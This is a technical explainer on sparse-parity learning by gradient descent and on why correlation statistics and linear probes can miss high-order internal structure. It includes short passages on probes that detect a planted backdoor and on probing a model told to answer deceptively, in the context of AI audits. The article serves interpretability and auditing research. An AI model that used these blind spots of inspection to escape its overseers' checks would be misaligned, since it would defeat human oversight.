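# Can gradient descent build internal structure that low-order inspection cannot see?

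## What does low-order inspection look at, and what can it miss?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. An input such as a sentence or an image enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The results, called activations, are the input to the next layer. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, sets the weights automatically. It starts from random weights and measures the loss, which is the network's average error on a batch of examples. It then computes which small change to each weight would lower the loss, takes a step in that direction, and repeats these steps many thousands of times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people therefore specify how a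 network learns but not what it learns.

To find out what a network has learned, researchers usually start with simple statistics. They check whether one neuron's activation rises and falls with some property of the input, or they fit a linear classifier to a whole layer of activations and see how well it predicts the property. These tests are called low-order because they use single variables or small groups of them. They cannot detect some functions, such as parity, the standard example, which show up only when all the relevant variables are considered together.

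### Parity and order

Suppose two bits, x₁ and x₂, are independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and the label y is their product, which is the exclusive-or function (XOR). The label is +1 when the bits agree and −1 when they differ.

| x₁ | x₂ | Do the bits agree? | y = x₁x₂ | x₁·y | x₂·y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | yes | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | yes | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | no | −1 | −1 | +1 |
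| −1 | +1 | no | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| | | | average: | 0 | 0 |

For variables like these, the correlation between a bit and the label is the average of their product, which is zero for both bits. x₁ alone gives no information about y, but the two bits together determine it.

With three bits and y = x₁x₂x₃, pairs are also useless. If x₁ and x₂ are fixed at any values, x₃ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1, so y is too. The label is statistically independent of every pair of bits, not just uncorrelated with them, so no test confined to pairs can detect the relationship. The same argument applies to the product of any set of ±1 bits, called a parity, which is +1 when the number of −1s is even and −1 when it is odd. A parity is independent of any collection of bits that omits at least one member of the set. Yet flipping any single member always flips the label, so changing the inputs can reveal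 a relationship that correlations miss.

The order of a dependence is the number of variables one must consider jointly to detect it. XOR has order two, and three-bit parity has order three. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a perceptron, an early kind of network with one layer of detectors feeding a weighted sum, cannot compute the parity of its inputs unless at least one detector connects to every input.

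Researchers now study versions of the problem in which the relevant bits sit among many irrelevant ones. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) defines the (n, k)-parity problem, in which the input has n random bits, the label is the parity of k of them, and the learner must work out which k. In one example, n = 50 and k = 3. An inspector with plenty of data could compute the correlation of each of the 50 bits with the label, then of all 1,225 pairs, and find only sampling noise. Among the 19,600 triples, exactly one has a correlation of 1. A computer can easily check 19,600 triples, but checking every group of ten among a thousand variables would take more than 10²³ tests. This growth is the practical reason inspection tends to stop at low order.

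### Fourier coefficients

Parities also serve as building blocks for every other function of bits. For a subset S of the bits, write χ_S(x) for the product of the bits in S. As O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, shows, any function f of ±1 bits has exactly one expansion of the form

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all subsets S. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to writing a function on an interval as a sum of sines and cosines, with parities as the basic waves. The number f̂(S) is a Fourier coefficient, and for fair, independent bits it equals the average of f(x)χ_S(x), that is, the correlation of f with the parity of that one subset. The order, or degree, of a term is the number of bits in S.

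O'Donnell's first example is the majority of three bits, which expands to

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

For any function with values ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so their sum at each order gives the fraction of the function's weight at that order. Three-bit majority has three quarters of its weight at order one and one quarter at order three. Inspecting single bits readily detects it, since each bit agrees with the majority 75% of the time. Three-bit parity also has a highest order of three, but all its weight is at that order. Low-order inspection can therefore detect a function only if it has low-order terms, and a complicated function may well have them.

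Different parities are uncorrelated. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, any bit in both subsets appears twice and drops out because its square is 1, leaving the product of the bits that belong to only one subset. If S and T differ, at least one such bit remains, and a product of fair, independent bits averages to zero.

As Barak and colleagues stress, correlation with the label gives no partial credit for finding some of the right bits. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and the guess is x₁x₂x₄. Two of the three bits are right, but the product of guess and label is x₃x₄, which averages to zero. The guess x₇x₈x₉ has no bits right and also scores zero. A learner that works from averages over the data therefore needs a lot of computation to find the right subset. The averages are exactly zero only when the bits are fair and independent, which is rare in real data.

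### Linear and nonlinear probes

Real networks rarely come with labelled bits, so researchers inspect their activations, usually with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The researcher freezes the network, records the vector of activations h at some layer for many inputs, and trains a classifier of the form w·h + b to predict a chosen property, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The probe measures how well a flat boundary in the space of activations separates inputs with the property from inputs without it. Linear probes take little enough compute that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) includes them among the classifiers it compares for use with Google's deployed models.

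Researchers judge a probe against chance. Accuracy alone can mislead because the baseline depends on how common the property is. If half the inputs have the property, guessing gives 50% accuracy, but if nine in ten have it, always answering yes gives 90%. Many papers instead report the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen input with the property higher than a randomly chosen input without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1, however common the property is.

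Suppose a layer's activations are the two bits x₁ and x₂, and a researcher trains a linear probe to predict their XOR. With all weights at zero, the slope of the probe's training loss depends only on the label's average and its correlation with each bit, all of which are zero. The usual loss for a linear classifier is convex, so where its slope is zero, it is at its minimum. Training therefore leaves the weights at zero, and the probe ignores its input.

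A weighted sum of bits has no correlation with their parity, but a yes-or-no decision made by thresholding that sum can be correlated with it. The rule "answer +1 only if both bits are +1" gets three of the four XOR rows right, and the opposite of majority agrees with three-bit parity on six of eight inputs. So 75% accuracy from a linear rule on a two- or three-bit parity would not mean that a linear direction represents it. By contrast, the AUC for XOR is exactly 0.5 for every weighted sum, because flipping both bits flips the sign of the sum but doesn't change the label.

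A nonlinear probe can also use products or other nonlinear functions of the activations. Given x₁ and x₂, it needs only the product x₁x₂. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, order probes by polynomial degree, starting with the linear probe at degree one. They prove that these polynomial families are the only ones of limited size that stay the same when one rotates, stretches or shifts the coordinates of the activations. This matters because a network's coordinates are partly arbitrary. A concept that looks like one neuron in one network may be spread over hundreds in another that behaves identically. Changing coordinates in this way can make a neuron-by-neuron search fail, but it cannot turn a degree-two relationship into a degree-one one.

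Each added degree greatly increases the number of coefficients a full probe has to fit. By Lee and Kondor's formula, a full probe on 1,000 activations has 1,001 coefficients at degree one, 501,501 at degree two and about 168 million at degree three. They reduce this number by restricting the form of the probe, for example to a product of two linear readings plus a linear term. On a task about agreement between words at different positions, their restricted degree-two probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 points of AUC across several sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models.

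Nonlinear probes can do worse than linear ones when examples are few. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) tested both kinds on six language models, looking for information related to social bias with 300 examples at a time, a realistic number for an audit. Over 72 settings, a small neural network probe scored 0.015 lower in AUC than the linear probe at the median, and a kernel method, another standard nonlinear classifier, scored 0.068 lower. The neural network improved on the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only four settings, and the kernel method did so in none. With so few examples, the nonlinear probes' extra flexibility mostly fitted noise.

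A nonlinear probe's success is hard to interpret, because a flexible probe given two bits will learn to compute their XOR whether or not the network ever does. Barez and colleagues distinguish between a property that is computable from the activations and one that is encoded in them, and high accuracy alone does not separate the two. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang proposed a partial check, which is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real ones. They found that linear probes had a wider gap than neural-network probes of similar accuracy when predicting parts of speech. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, but the preference also favours low-order structure. A linear probe's failure is weak evidence that a property is absent, and Barez and colleagues list inferring absence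 from such a failure among the misuses of probing.

### Reading a feature and relying on it

Even a good probe shows only that a feature can be read from the activations, not that the network relies on it. The network relies on the feature if changing it inside the network changes the output.

A probe can detect information that a model does not need for its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in the trained models with 78 to 83% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, and did about as well on models whose training data mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. With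 random starting vectors, the probe's accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63%.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer factual questions deceptively. They took a linear probe for truth and broke the activations it reads into thousands of features. When they removed features that both the probe and the model's answer were sensitive to, between 13 and 27% of the model's true-or-false answers flipped. Removing features that mainly affected the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

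Reading information from a model's activations is enough for some purposes, such as warning of bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detect when a model with a deliberately planted backdoor is about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99. Such a probe only has to pick up a dependable correlate of the bad behaviour, but explaining why the model behaves as it does requires evidence that the model relies on what the probe reads.

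### Four things to inspect

"Hidden" means little until one says where the inspector is looking. There are four candidates: the training data, the loss curve (the record of the loss during training), the activations and the weights. A network small enough to write out shows how far they can differ. It computes XOR with two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, −x₁ − x₂), output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.

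In the training data, neither bit correlates with the label. But the output is a linear function of the hidden activations h₁ and h₂, so a linear probe on the hidden layer predicts the label perfectly, and h₁ alone has a correlation of 0.58 with it. The same probe on the raw bits finds nothing. The weights may be just as revealing. If the input had 48 more bits that the network ignored, their weights would be zero, and the two relevant bits would stand out by the size of their weights alone. The loss curve shows at most when a network learned something, not which bits are involved. For sparse parities, Barak and colleagues found steady progress during training that did not show up in the loss or the error rate.

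The distinction matters for audits because auditors rarely get all four. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. It is meant to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards.

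Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, note that recent audits had relied mainly on black-box access, in which the auditor can only query a system and observe its outputs, and so gets none of the four. White-box access adds the weights and activations, and what they call outside-the-box access adds the training data and documentation. Brundage and colleagues list activations, weights and saved training checkpoints among the things a company might share, but they list summaries of the training data rather than the data itself. If such a summary gave only the frequency of every variable and the correlation of every pair, then a summary of data whose labels are a three-bit parity of fair, independent bits would look the same, apart from sampling noise, as one of data with random labels.

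## Can gradient descent learn a function with no low-order correlations?

Gradient descent can learn such a function if only a few input bits matter. Ordinary networks trained this way learn a parity of two, three or four bits hidden among dozens of irrelevant ones, even though no smaller group of bits carries any information about the label. The computation needed grows roughly as n^k, where n is the number of input bits and k the number of relevant ones. On parities of very many bits, training from the usual random starting weights makes no progress.

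The success is surprising because gradient descent, like an inspector who computes correlations, works from averages. Each weight update depends on the average of some function of the input and the label over a batch of examples. If the label is a parity, nearly all such averages are close to what random labels would give.

### The statistical query bound

Computer scientists study this limitation through statistical query algorithms, which never see individual examples. The algorithm chooses a function φ(x, y) of the input and the label, with values between −1 and 1, and receives the average of φ over the data, with an error of at most τ. Michael Kearns proved in 1998 that no such algorithm can efficiently learn the parity of an unknown subset of bits (recounted in Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*). The result also applies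 to gradient descent on the full data, because a gradient is an average.

A single query φ(x, y) shows why. Because y is either +1 or −1, φ splits into a part a(x) that doesn't depend on the label and a part y·g(x) that does. The average of a(x) is the same whichever bits are relevant. If S is the relevant subset, the average of y·g(x) is the Fourier coefficient of g at S. The squares of g's coefficients add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² subsets can have a coefficient larger than τ in magnitude. For every other subset, the true answer is within τ of the answer random labels would give, and the algorithm may receive the random-label answer instead. It then learns only that S is not one of the few subsets with a larger coefficient.

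With τ = 0.1, each query eliminates at most 100 subsets. Three relevant bits among 50 could be any of 19,600 subsets, so an algorithm needs at least 196 queries to be sure of the answer. For ten relevant bits among 1,000, it needs more than 10²¹.

In a neural network each weight's gradient counts as one query, so a wide network makes many queries at every step. A larger batch can also speed up the search by making the averages more precise, but sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the batch size, so halving τ takes four times as many examples. Roughly, the number of queries times the number of examples used for each query must be at least the number of candidate subsets, which for small k is about n^k/k!.

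### Data and computation

The difficulty is in searching the subsets, since a few examples are enough to identify the right one. A wrong subset agrees with the true label on half of all inputs, so each noiseless example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. With 19,600 subsets, 15 examples leave fewer than one wrong candidate on average, and after 20 the chance that any survives is under 2%. Checking every triple against 20 examples would therefore almost certainly find the right one.

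If the data is noiseless, an algorithm that handles examples individually can even find S easily. Writing 0 for +1 and 1 for −1 turns a parity into a sum where only whether the total is odd or even matters. Each example then becomes a linear equation, with an unknown for each bit that is 1 if the bit belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove unknowns, recovers S from slightly more than n examples, whatever the size of k. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) gives a running time on the order of md² for m equations in d unknowns, or about 150,000 elementary operations for 60 examples of 50 bits.

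A little noise makes this method fail. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong and the method adds 25 equations together. The sum is correct only if an even number of the 25 labels are wrong, which happens 50.2% of the time. Gradient descent is much less sensitive to noise, since wrong labels only shrink the averages it uses. Barak and colleagues report that both their experimental results and their proofs hold when some labels are randomly flipped.

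Many researchers believe that no algorithm can learn noisy sparse parities much faster than n^k. More precisely, the conjecture, which Barak and colleagues trace to Michael Alekhnovich in 2003, is that the exponent must grow in proportion to k. If the conjecture holds, replacing gradient descent with a better training method would not remove this growth.

No published result had proved or disproved the conjecture by early December 2026. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm, from 2015, takes time n^(ck) for a constant c below 1. This is faster than brute force, but the exponent still grows in proportion to k. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (Vardi, November 2026) still gives an exponent proportional to k for the best known way to learn an arbitrary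 function of k unknown bits from noiseless examples.

Cryptographers rely on the general version of the problem, in which the secret subset can have any size. The best classical attacks on it take exponential time at the sizes of interest (Shiu, *Quantum Approaches to Learning Parity with Noise*, 2026). Confidence that this version is hard does not carry over directly to sparse parities, because limiting the secret to k bits makes it easier to find (*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic*, 2026). Even for the general problem, the known reductions from other hard problems do not rule out algorithms whose running time grows only a little faster than a polynomial (*Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, 2026).

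Assumptions of this sort sometimes fail. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponential time hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard it is to satisfy logical formulas, is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post on the proof, lists the results it undermines, including a lower bound of about n^k on the time needed to find k mutually connected nodes in a network of n. The noisy-parity conjecture looks similar but does not rest on that hypothesis. The quantum algorithms that Anthropic published in late 2026 do not bear on the conjecture either, because they concern structured lattices, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

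### Experiments on small parities

Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can find sparse parities, using 15 network configurations. Six were standard two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units. Eight used neurons with unusual activation functions, such as a zigzag or a sine wave, which let a single neuron compute a parity. The last, called a PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the inputs together. They trained these networks on inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant ones, drawing fresh examples at every step. They also varied the batch size from 1 to 1,024, the distribution of the starting weights and the loss function, for a total of more than 13,000 combinations.

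Every combination met the paper's success criterion, which required at least 20% of 25 runs to reach 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps, for at least one of four learning rates. Chance accuracy is 50%, so no run could pass by luck, but a setting could pass even if 20 of its 25 runs failed. The experiments show that gradient descent can find these functions in a wide range of ordinary settings, but not that it does so every time.

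Some configurations succeeded only with batches of 16 or more. These were two-layer networks with k hidden units, the minimum needed to represent the parity, and a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models). The transformer also needed Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight.

The problems were small enough for brute force. The largest, with k = 4 relevant bits among n = 30, has 27,405 candidate subsets, well under the 100,000 steps allowed, so success alone doesn't rule out blind search. But a blind search sometimes succeeds in its first few tries, and Barak and colleagues saw no such early successes in a million training runs, which is better evidence against it. Running time grew as a power of n for small inputs, with an exponent that depended on k, but the exponent rose as n increased. The experiments therefore support a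 running time of about n^k on small problems and leave open how much worse ordinary training does on large ones.

### The Fourier gap

A single neuron is enough to show where gradient descent gets its information. In this example, n = 5 and the label is y = x₁x₂. The neuron has a ReLU activation and a weight of 1 on every input, so its output is ŷ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅). The loss is the correlation loss, −yŷ, which is low when the output is large on inputs labelled +1 and small on inputs labelled −1.

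The neuron is on when its weighted sum is positive, which here means most of the bits are +1. When it is off, a small change to a weight has no effect. The slope of the loss with respect to weight i is therefore minus the average of y·xᵢ, where inputs that leave the neuron off count as zero.

For the relevant bit x₁, the product y·x₁ equals x₂, and for the irrelevant bit x₃, y·x₃ equals x₁x₂x₃. The table shows the sum of each product over the 16 inputs that switch the neuron on.

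| Number of +1 bits | Inputs | Sum of x₂ | Sum of x₁x₂x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 16 | 6 | −2 |

Dividing by 32, the number of inputs, and changing the sign gives a slope of −0.1875 for the relevant weights and +0.0625 for the irrelevant ones. Gradient descent moves against the slope, so a single step with a learning rate of 1 raises the two relevant weights to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. The relevant weights are now larger than the others, although neither relevant input is correlated with the label on its own.

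Without the on-off switch, the gradient would be zero for every weight, as it is for a linear probe. The switch multiplies y·xᵢ by a majority vote over all five bits, which contains terms of order one, three and five. The gradient for one weight therefore depends on all five bits jointly, even though it looks like a statistic about one variable, so training can pick up what a table of single-bit and pairwise correlations misses.

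The same calculation works for other sizes. Multiplying the parity by xᵢ leaves a parity of order k − 1 if bit i is relevant and k + 1 if it is irrelevant. The slopes are therefore Fourier coefficients of the neuron's on-off function at those two orders, and the relevant bits can be distinguished whenever the lower-order coefficient is larger. Barak and colleagues call the difference in size the Fourier gap, which is 0.1875 − 0.0625 = 0.125 in the example. For a neuron with equal weights, the gap shrinks in proportion to n^(−(k−1)/2).

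With n = 101 and two relevant bits (k = 2), the slope for a relevant weight has magnitude 0.040. With k = 4, the magnitude is 0.00040, compared with about 0.00001 for an irrelevant weight. Training estimates these slopes from samples, and the sampling noise shrinks to the size of the signal after about 320 examples when k = 2 and about 3.1 million when k = 4. In general, the number of examples needed grows as n^(k−1).

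Parities of an odd number of bits need a small change to the neuron. A majority vote has no terms of even order, so with k = 3 the coefficients of order two and four are zero and this neuron gets no signal. Adding a constant, called a bias, to the weighted sum removes the symmetry and introduces terms of even order.

### Proofs of convergence

A single ReLU neuron can reveal which bits matter but cannot compute their parity, so Barak and colleagues extended the argument to a complete two-layer ReLU network. They proved that gradient descent brings its expected loss below any chosen level when k is even and n is odd and sufficiently large compared with k. The network needs on the order of k·2^k hidden units, up to logarithmic factors. Apart from those factors, the number of units does not have to grow with n. The number of steps is polynomial in n for a fixed k.

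The proof requires the weights to start from a particular pattern of +1s and −1s, so that each neuron's on-off function resembles a majority vote. It also requires each batch to contain at least n^k examples, up to constants and logarithms, which is about 6.8 million for n = 51 and k = 4. With batches that large, the relevant bits emerge in a single step. The experiments succeeded without either condition, using several random starting distributions and as little as one example per step. Barak and colleagues leave a proof for those settings as an open problem. The difficulty is showing that the on-off function of a neuron with arbitrary weights has a large enough Fourier gap.

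They did prove convergence at any batch size for a simplified PolyNet, in which each of the k weighted sums covers its own block of inputs and each block contains exactly one relevant bit. The bound is about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, which is much weaker than n^k. For standard networks, *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 result by Kou and colleagues that about n^(k−1) examples are enough, which matches the statistical query bound.

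In these small networks, success also implies that the hidden layer has changed. If training adjusted only the output weights and left the hidden layer at its random starting values, the network would compute a weighted sum of fixed features. Barak and colleagues show that such a network does hardly better on some parity than one that always outputs zero, unless the number of features times the squared size of the output weights is comparable to the number of subsets. A network with ten hidden units and modest weights is far below that threshold, so to learn every parity of a given size, it has to build the relevant feature during training. The loss can stay almost flat while the weights move to build it.

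### Large parities

The statistical query bound suggests that gradient descent cannot learn large parities, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) points out two weaknesses in it. The proof lets an adversary choose the errors in the averages, whereas the errors in real training are random. It also shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, perhaps a different one for each algorithm, so it cannot explain why training fails on one particular function, such as the parity of all the input bits. There is only one such function for a given n, and a program that always returned it would learn it perfectly.

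Shoshani and Shamir prove that standard training fails on it, and on every other fixed parity of enough bits. Their network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, with weights drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. They train it on the correlation loss by perturbed gradient descent, which computes the exact average gradient at each step and then adds Gaussian noise. A network with k + 1 hidden units can represent a parity of k bits exactly and reach a loss of −1. But after training, the loss almost certainly stays within e^(−k/18) of zero, the value for a network whose output doesn't depend on its input, unless the number of steps or the width is exponentially large in k.

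The theorem's constants are conservative. With noise of variance 1 and a network just wide enough to represent the parity, the theorem applies only to parities of well over a thousand bits. In practice, training fails on much smaller parities, as Shoshani and Shamir note, so the theorem is more useful for explaining why training fails than for predicting the size at which it does.

The proof depends on how strongly the on-off function of a neuron with random weights correlates with a given parity. It computes the average squared correlation from the probability that the neuron is on for both of two random inputs. This probability depends only on how closely the inputs agree, so it can be expanded in powers of that agreement. Multiplying by the parity of each input and averaging removes every power below the order of the parity, for the same reason that a parity is uncorrelated with any function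 of only some of its bits. For a parity of order j, the lowest power that can remain has an average of j!/n^j.

That expression explains how training can learn small parities and fail on large ones. If j is fixed at 1 or 3, j!/n^j shrinks only as a power of n, and a large enough batch can compensate. If j grows with n, the total, including the later terms, falls exponentially, and Shoshani and Shamir bound it by 6e^(−j/4). Their theorem shows that the number of steps needed grows faster than any polynomial in n once k grows faster than the logarithm of n. Barak and colleagues studied parities of two to four bits, so their results do not conflict with this one.

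### The effect of the starting weights

A neuron with equal weights behaves very differently on large parities. The on-off function of the five-bit neuron above has a coefficient of 0.1875 on single bits, −0.0625 on triples and 0.1875 on all five bits together, so it correlates as strongly with the parity of all the bits as with a single bit. The next table gives the sizes of the corresponding coefficients for n = 101, alongside their typical sizes for Gaussian weights.

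| Order of the parity | Equal weights | Gaussian weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 |
| 101 (all bits) | 0.040 | below 0.00001 |

The choice of starting distribution makes practically no difference at low orders, which fits Barak and colleagues' finding that small parities are learnable from several such distributions. For the parity of all 101 bits, the choice determines whether gradient descent has any signal to follow.

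Abbe and colleagues show that this affects the whole course of training. They start each hidden weight at +1 or −1 with equal probability. Such a neuron is equivalent to one with equal weights, because flipping the inputs with negative weights changes the full parity at most by an overall sign. A two-layer ReLU network of polynomial size that starts this way learns the full parity perfectly in a polynomial number of steps, and the same holds for parities that leave out a fixed number of bits. They also prove that, for every parity of at least half the bits, the same kind of network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps if it starts from Gaussian weights and is trained with the correlation loss and some noise in the gradients.

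Learning the full parity with ±1 weights is sensitive to noise in those weights. Abbe and colleagues proved that it still works after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to about 1/n. With a large enough constant standard deviation, the useful signal in the hidden layer's gradients becomes exponentially small. Abbe and colleagues leave open what happens between these noise levels. Using ±1 weights also doesn't help with parities of intermediate size. For example, with n = 101, a neuron with equal weights has a coefficient of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ at order 51. The paper cites a 2020 proof by Abbe and Sandon that training with large batches and limited precision fails whenever both k and n − k grow with n, for any starting distribution that treats all inputs alike.

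Gradient descent also has to build much less to learn the full parity from ±1 weights than to learn a sparse one. In one of Abbe and colleagues' proofs, the hidden layer never changes, and a single gradient step on the output weights is enough. Each ±1 neuron already counts the negative bits, up to some sign flips, and the parity depends only on that count. The random starting weights therefore supply the high-order features, and gradient descent only has to combine them. For n bits, the proof needs on the order of n⁴ ReLU neurons, or n² if the activation function also has an upper limit. For 50 bits, that is about six million or 2,500 neurons, ignoring constants.

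To predict such outcomes, Abbe and colleagues define gradient alignment as the average squared difference, at the start of training, between the gradients on true and random labels. If this alignment is exponentially small, training cannot succeed in a polynomial number of steps under their conditions. The result covers any distribution of inputs and any network whose last layer is linear, so in principle it applies well beyond parities. But it requires the correlation loss, as does Shoshani and Shamir's result for full networks. Neither proof covers the losses that practitioners normally use with multi-layer networks.

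No theorem could rule out learning parities by gradient descent for every network and starting point. Shoshani and Shamir cite constructions by Abbe and colleagues in which the architecture and starting weights make stochastic gradient descent carry out Gaussian elimination, and so learn any parity. Nobody would choose such a network without already having the algorithm in mind. The negative results concern networks that people might use, trained on data without the lower-order correlations that can make a high-order function much easier to learn.

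### Width, precision and flat regions

*Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (Singh, De Llanza and Buckley, 2026) compares the resources a network needs to represent a sparse parity, which depends on only k of n input bits, with those it needs to learn one. Once the relevant bits are known, a number of hidden units proportional to k is enough, however many irrelevant inputs there are. To find those bits from noisy gradients, the network needs either many different neurons or very precise averages. In the paper's idealised model, the number of fresh examples times the effective width has to reach about n^(k−1), up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on k. With 100 inputs and three relevant bits, that product is around 10,000, which might mean 1,000 examples for an effective width of 10, or 100 examples for an effective width of 100.

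Effective width is the number of independent directions needed to approximate the activities of all the neurons, so a thousand near-copies of one neuron count as one. Such redundancy may partly explain why, when Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities of three bits among 40, extra width at first shortened training and then stopped helping. Singh and colleagues' bounds describe what an ideal learner could do with a varied set of neurons, and standard training may not do as well.

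Furman and colleagues study tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of model that combines its inputs by multiplication along the branches of a tree. They prove that from any imperfect setting of the weights, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without ever going uphill. Yet these models, which can represent parities, are as hard to train on them, in the statistical query sense, as neural networks are. The difficulty therefore doesn't come from bad local minima that the weights could leave only by raising the loss.

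But the path can start out almost flat. For a parity of n bits, there is a half-learned solution near which a small change to the weights lowers the loss by at most roughly the size of that change raised to the power n/2. With 40 bits, moving the weights by 0.1 would lower the loss by something like 0.1²⁰, or 10⁻²⁰, which any realistic amount of gradient noise would swamp. Furman and colleagues conjecture that similar flat regions explain why other targets are hard to learn, but they have proved this only for parity in these simplified models.

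## What happens inside the network while the loss stays flat?

When a network learns a sparse parity, its loss usually stays near the value for guessing for most of training and then falls quickly. This plateau could reflect random search, in which the weights wander until they happen to reach a solution, or hidden progress, in which they move steadily towards one long before the loss falls. Experiments and proofs on small networks support hidden progress. Researchers have since found gradual internal changes during plateaus in other tasks, but they chose most of their measures of progress after they understood the solution.

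### Random search

A random search would sometimes succeed almost at once, but none of Barak and colleagues' million training runs did. If each step tested a random set of three of the 50 bits, about 51 runs in a million would find the right set on the first step. The training times instead had a sharp lower limit and a long tail of slow runs.

Training time depended mostly on the starting weights. When Barak and colleagues trained repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random examples, the loss curves and training times were similar. If sampling noise had moved the weights at random until they reached a solution, different examples should have changed the curves and times much more.

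If every neuron searched independently, a network with r neurons would finish about r times as fast. Barak and colleagues tried up to three million neurons, with 1,000 runs per setting, and found that the speed-up from extra width levelled off. Extra neurons helped mainly by making very slow runs rarer.

These results are evidence against a memoryless search, in which the chance of success at the next step does not depend on the current weights. They do not by themselves establish gradual improvement. Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function of the training state that helps predict how much longer training will take. They point out that even a program that checks subsets in a fixed order has a progress measure, which is the number of subsets already checked. The weights provide stronger evidence of gradual improvement.

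### The largest weight movement

Barak and colleagues measure hidden progress by subtracting each weight's starting value from its current value and taking the largest absolute difference. Computing this does not require knowing which bits matter.

The measure works because signal and noise accumulate at different rates. At each step, a weight moves by the true slope of the loss plus some sampling noise. The noise changes sign from step to step and partly cancels, so its total after t steps is proportional to √t. The true slope keeps the same direction, so its contribution grows in proportion to t. This contribution is larger for the relevant weights because of the Fourier gap.

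In the neuron with 101 equal weights and two relevant bits, the slope on a relevant weight was 0.040, and drift and noise are about equal after 320 examples, as calculated earlier. With one example per step and a learning rate of 0.001, a relevant weight drifts by 0.20 over 5,000 examples, while noise typically moves any weight by 0.05. The largest of the 101 noise movements would usually be only about 0.14, so the relevant weights stand out by then.

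This calculation treats the slopes as fixed at their starting values, and Barak and colleagues sketch the argument rather than prove it. In their small experiments on a neuron with a sine activation, the Fourier gap tended to grow during training, which would help the relevant weights further.

The largest change in any weight from its starting value grew throughout the plateau. It also behaved visibly differently when the network was trained on random labels, an important control because weights move in that case too. The loss fell only once the relevant weights had become larger than all the irrelevant ones. Before that point, an inspector with only the current weights could mistake a weight that started large for a relevant one. An inspector who had also saved the starting weights could instead compare how far each weight had moved.

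### A plateau without noise

A plateau can appear even when training involves no randomness. Barak and colleagues proved this for the simplified PolyNet, in which each block of inputs has one relevant bit, assuming exact average gradients and infinitely small steps.

Under the correlation loss, the irrelevant weights have zero average slope and never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If all weights start at 1 and there are three blocks, the relevant weights share a single value v, which follows the equation

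dv/dt = v², with solution v = 1/(1 − t).

Growth is slow at first and then explosive. Halfway to t = 1, when v becomes infinite, v has only reached 2.

Now suppose each block has 1,000 bits. The 999 irrelevant bits contribute a sum that is typically about 32 in magnitude, so a relevant weight of 2 rarely changes the sign of the block's total. When v reaches 11, at t = 0.91, each block has the right sign about 64% of the time, and the product of the three signs is right only 51% of the time. The error therefore stays at or above 49% for the first 91% of training and falls to zero in the remaining 9%. With four blocks of the same size, the corresponding figure is 99.6%. By Barak and colleagues' theorem, this fraction approaches 100% for three or more blocks as the blocks get larger.

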